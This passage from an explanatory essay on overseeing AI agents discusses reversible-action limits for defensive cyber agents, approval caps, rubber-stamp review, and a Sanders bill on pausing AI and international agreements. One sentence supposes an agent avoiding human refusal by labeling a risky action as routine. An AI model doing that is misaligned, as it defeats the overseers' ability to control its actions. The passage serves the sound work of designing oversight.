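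The best approach is to let defensive agents act without approval when their actions are easy to reverse. An agent could disconnect an office computer within seconds, and staff could reconnect it if the alarm proved false. Wiping the computer, or disconnecting the controls of a running treatment plant, would still need a person's approval. A fixed cap on disconnections without approval would guard against repeating the same mistake across many computers. If an agent at a company with 5,000 office computers could disconnect no more than 50 without approval, it could not shut down the whole office because of one misread alert.

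This arrangement would slow defenders during a large attack, when more than 50 computers might need isolating. The company could set a higher cap for emergencies, but it would have to decide in advance who could raise the cap, and that person would have to be reachable at night.

### Human approval as a formality

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and may go for weeks without learning that the review is failing. Requiring more approvals makes the problem worse, because each one gets less attention.

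Approval has to be selective because people can't review every action. If a cluster takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. If only 1% of the actions are hard to reverse, and the rest run within automatic limits, one person could review those 100 actions in a day and spend almost five minutes on each. The agent must not decide which actions need approval, because it could avoid a refusal by labeling an action as routine.

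Giving a supervisor more time helps only if the supervisor can check something besides the agent's own summary. A company could also test whether its supervisors are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse.

### Rivals who will not stop

Opponents of sweeping restrictions argue that if the United States slows down, China will continue and take the lead. Sanders replies that the two countries would have to cooperate, and cites the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls.

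The comparison shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but not that this agreement would be easy to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles and watch their destruction. Checking that no data centre is training a forbidden model would probably require access to its computers, and a finished model fits on a storage device small enough to hide in a bag. The bill's pause also does not depend on other countries pausing first, so the United States could face the drawbacks of a pause before it had an agreement.

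This objection is much weaker against limits on how organisations use agents. A water utility can bar agents from changing the chlorine dose without making its country fall behind in AI development. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, goes further in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will sell more of them. He offers no evidence that customers will behave this way, but a utility would have good reason to prefer an agent it could stop.
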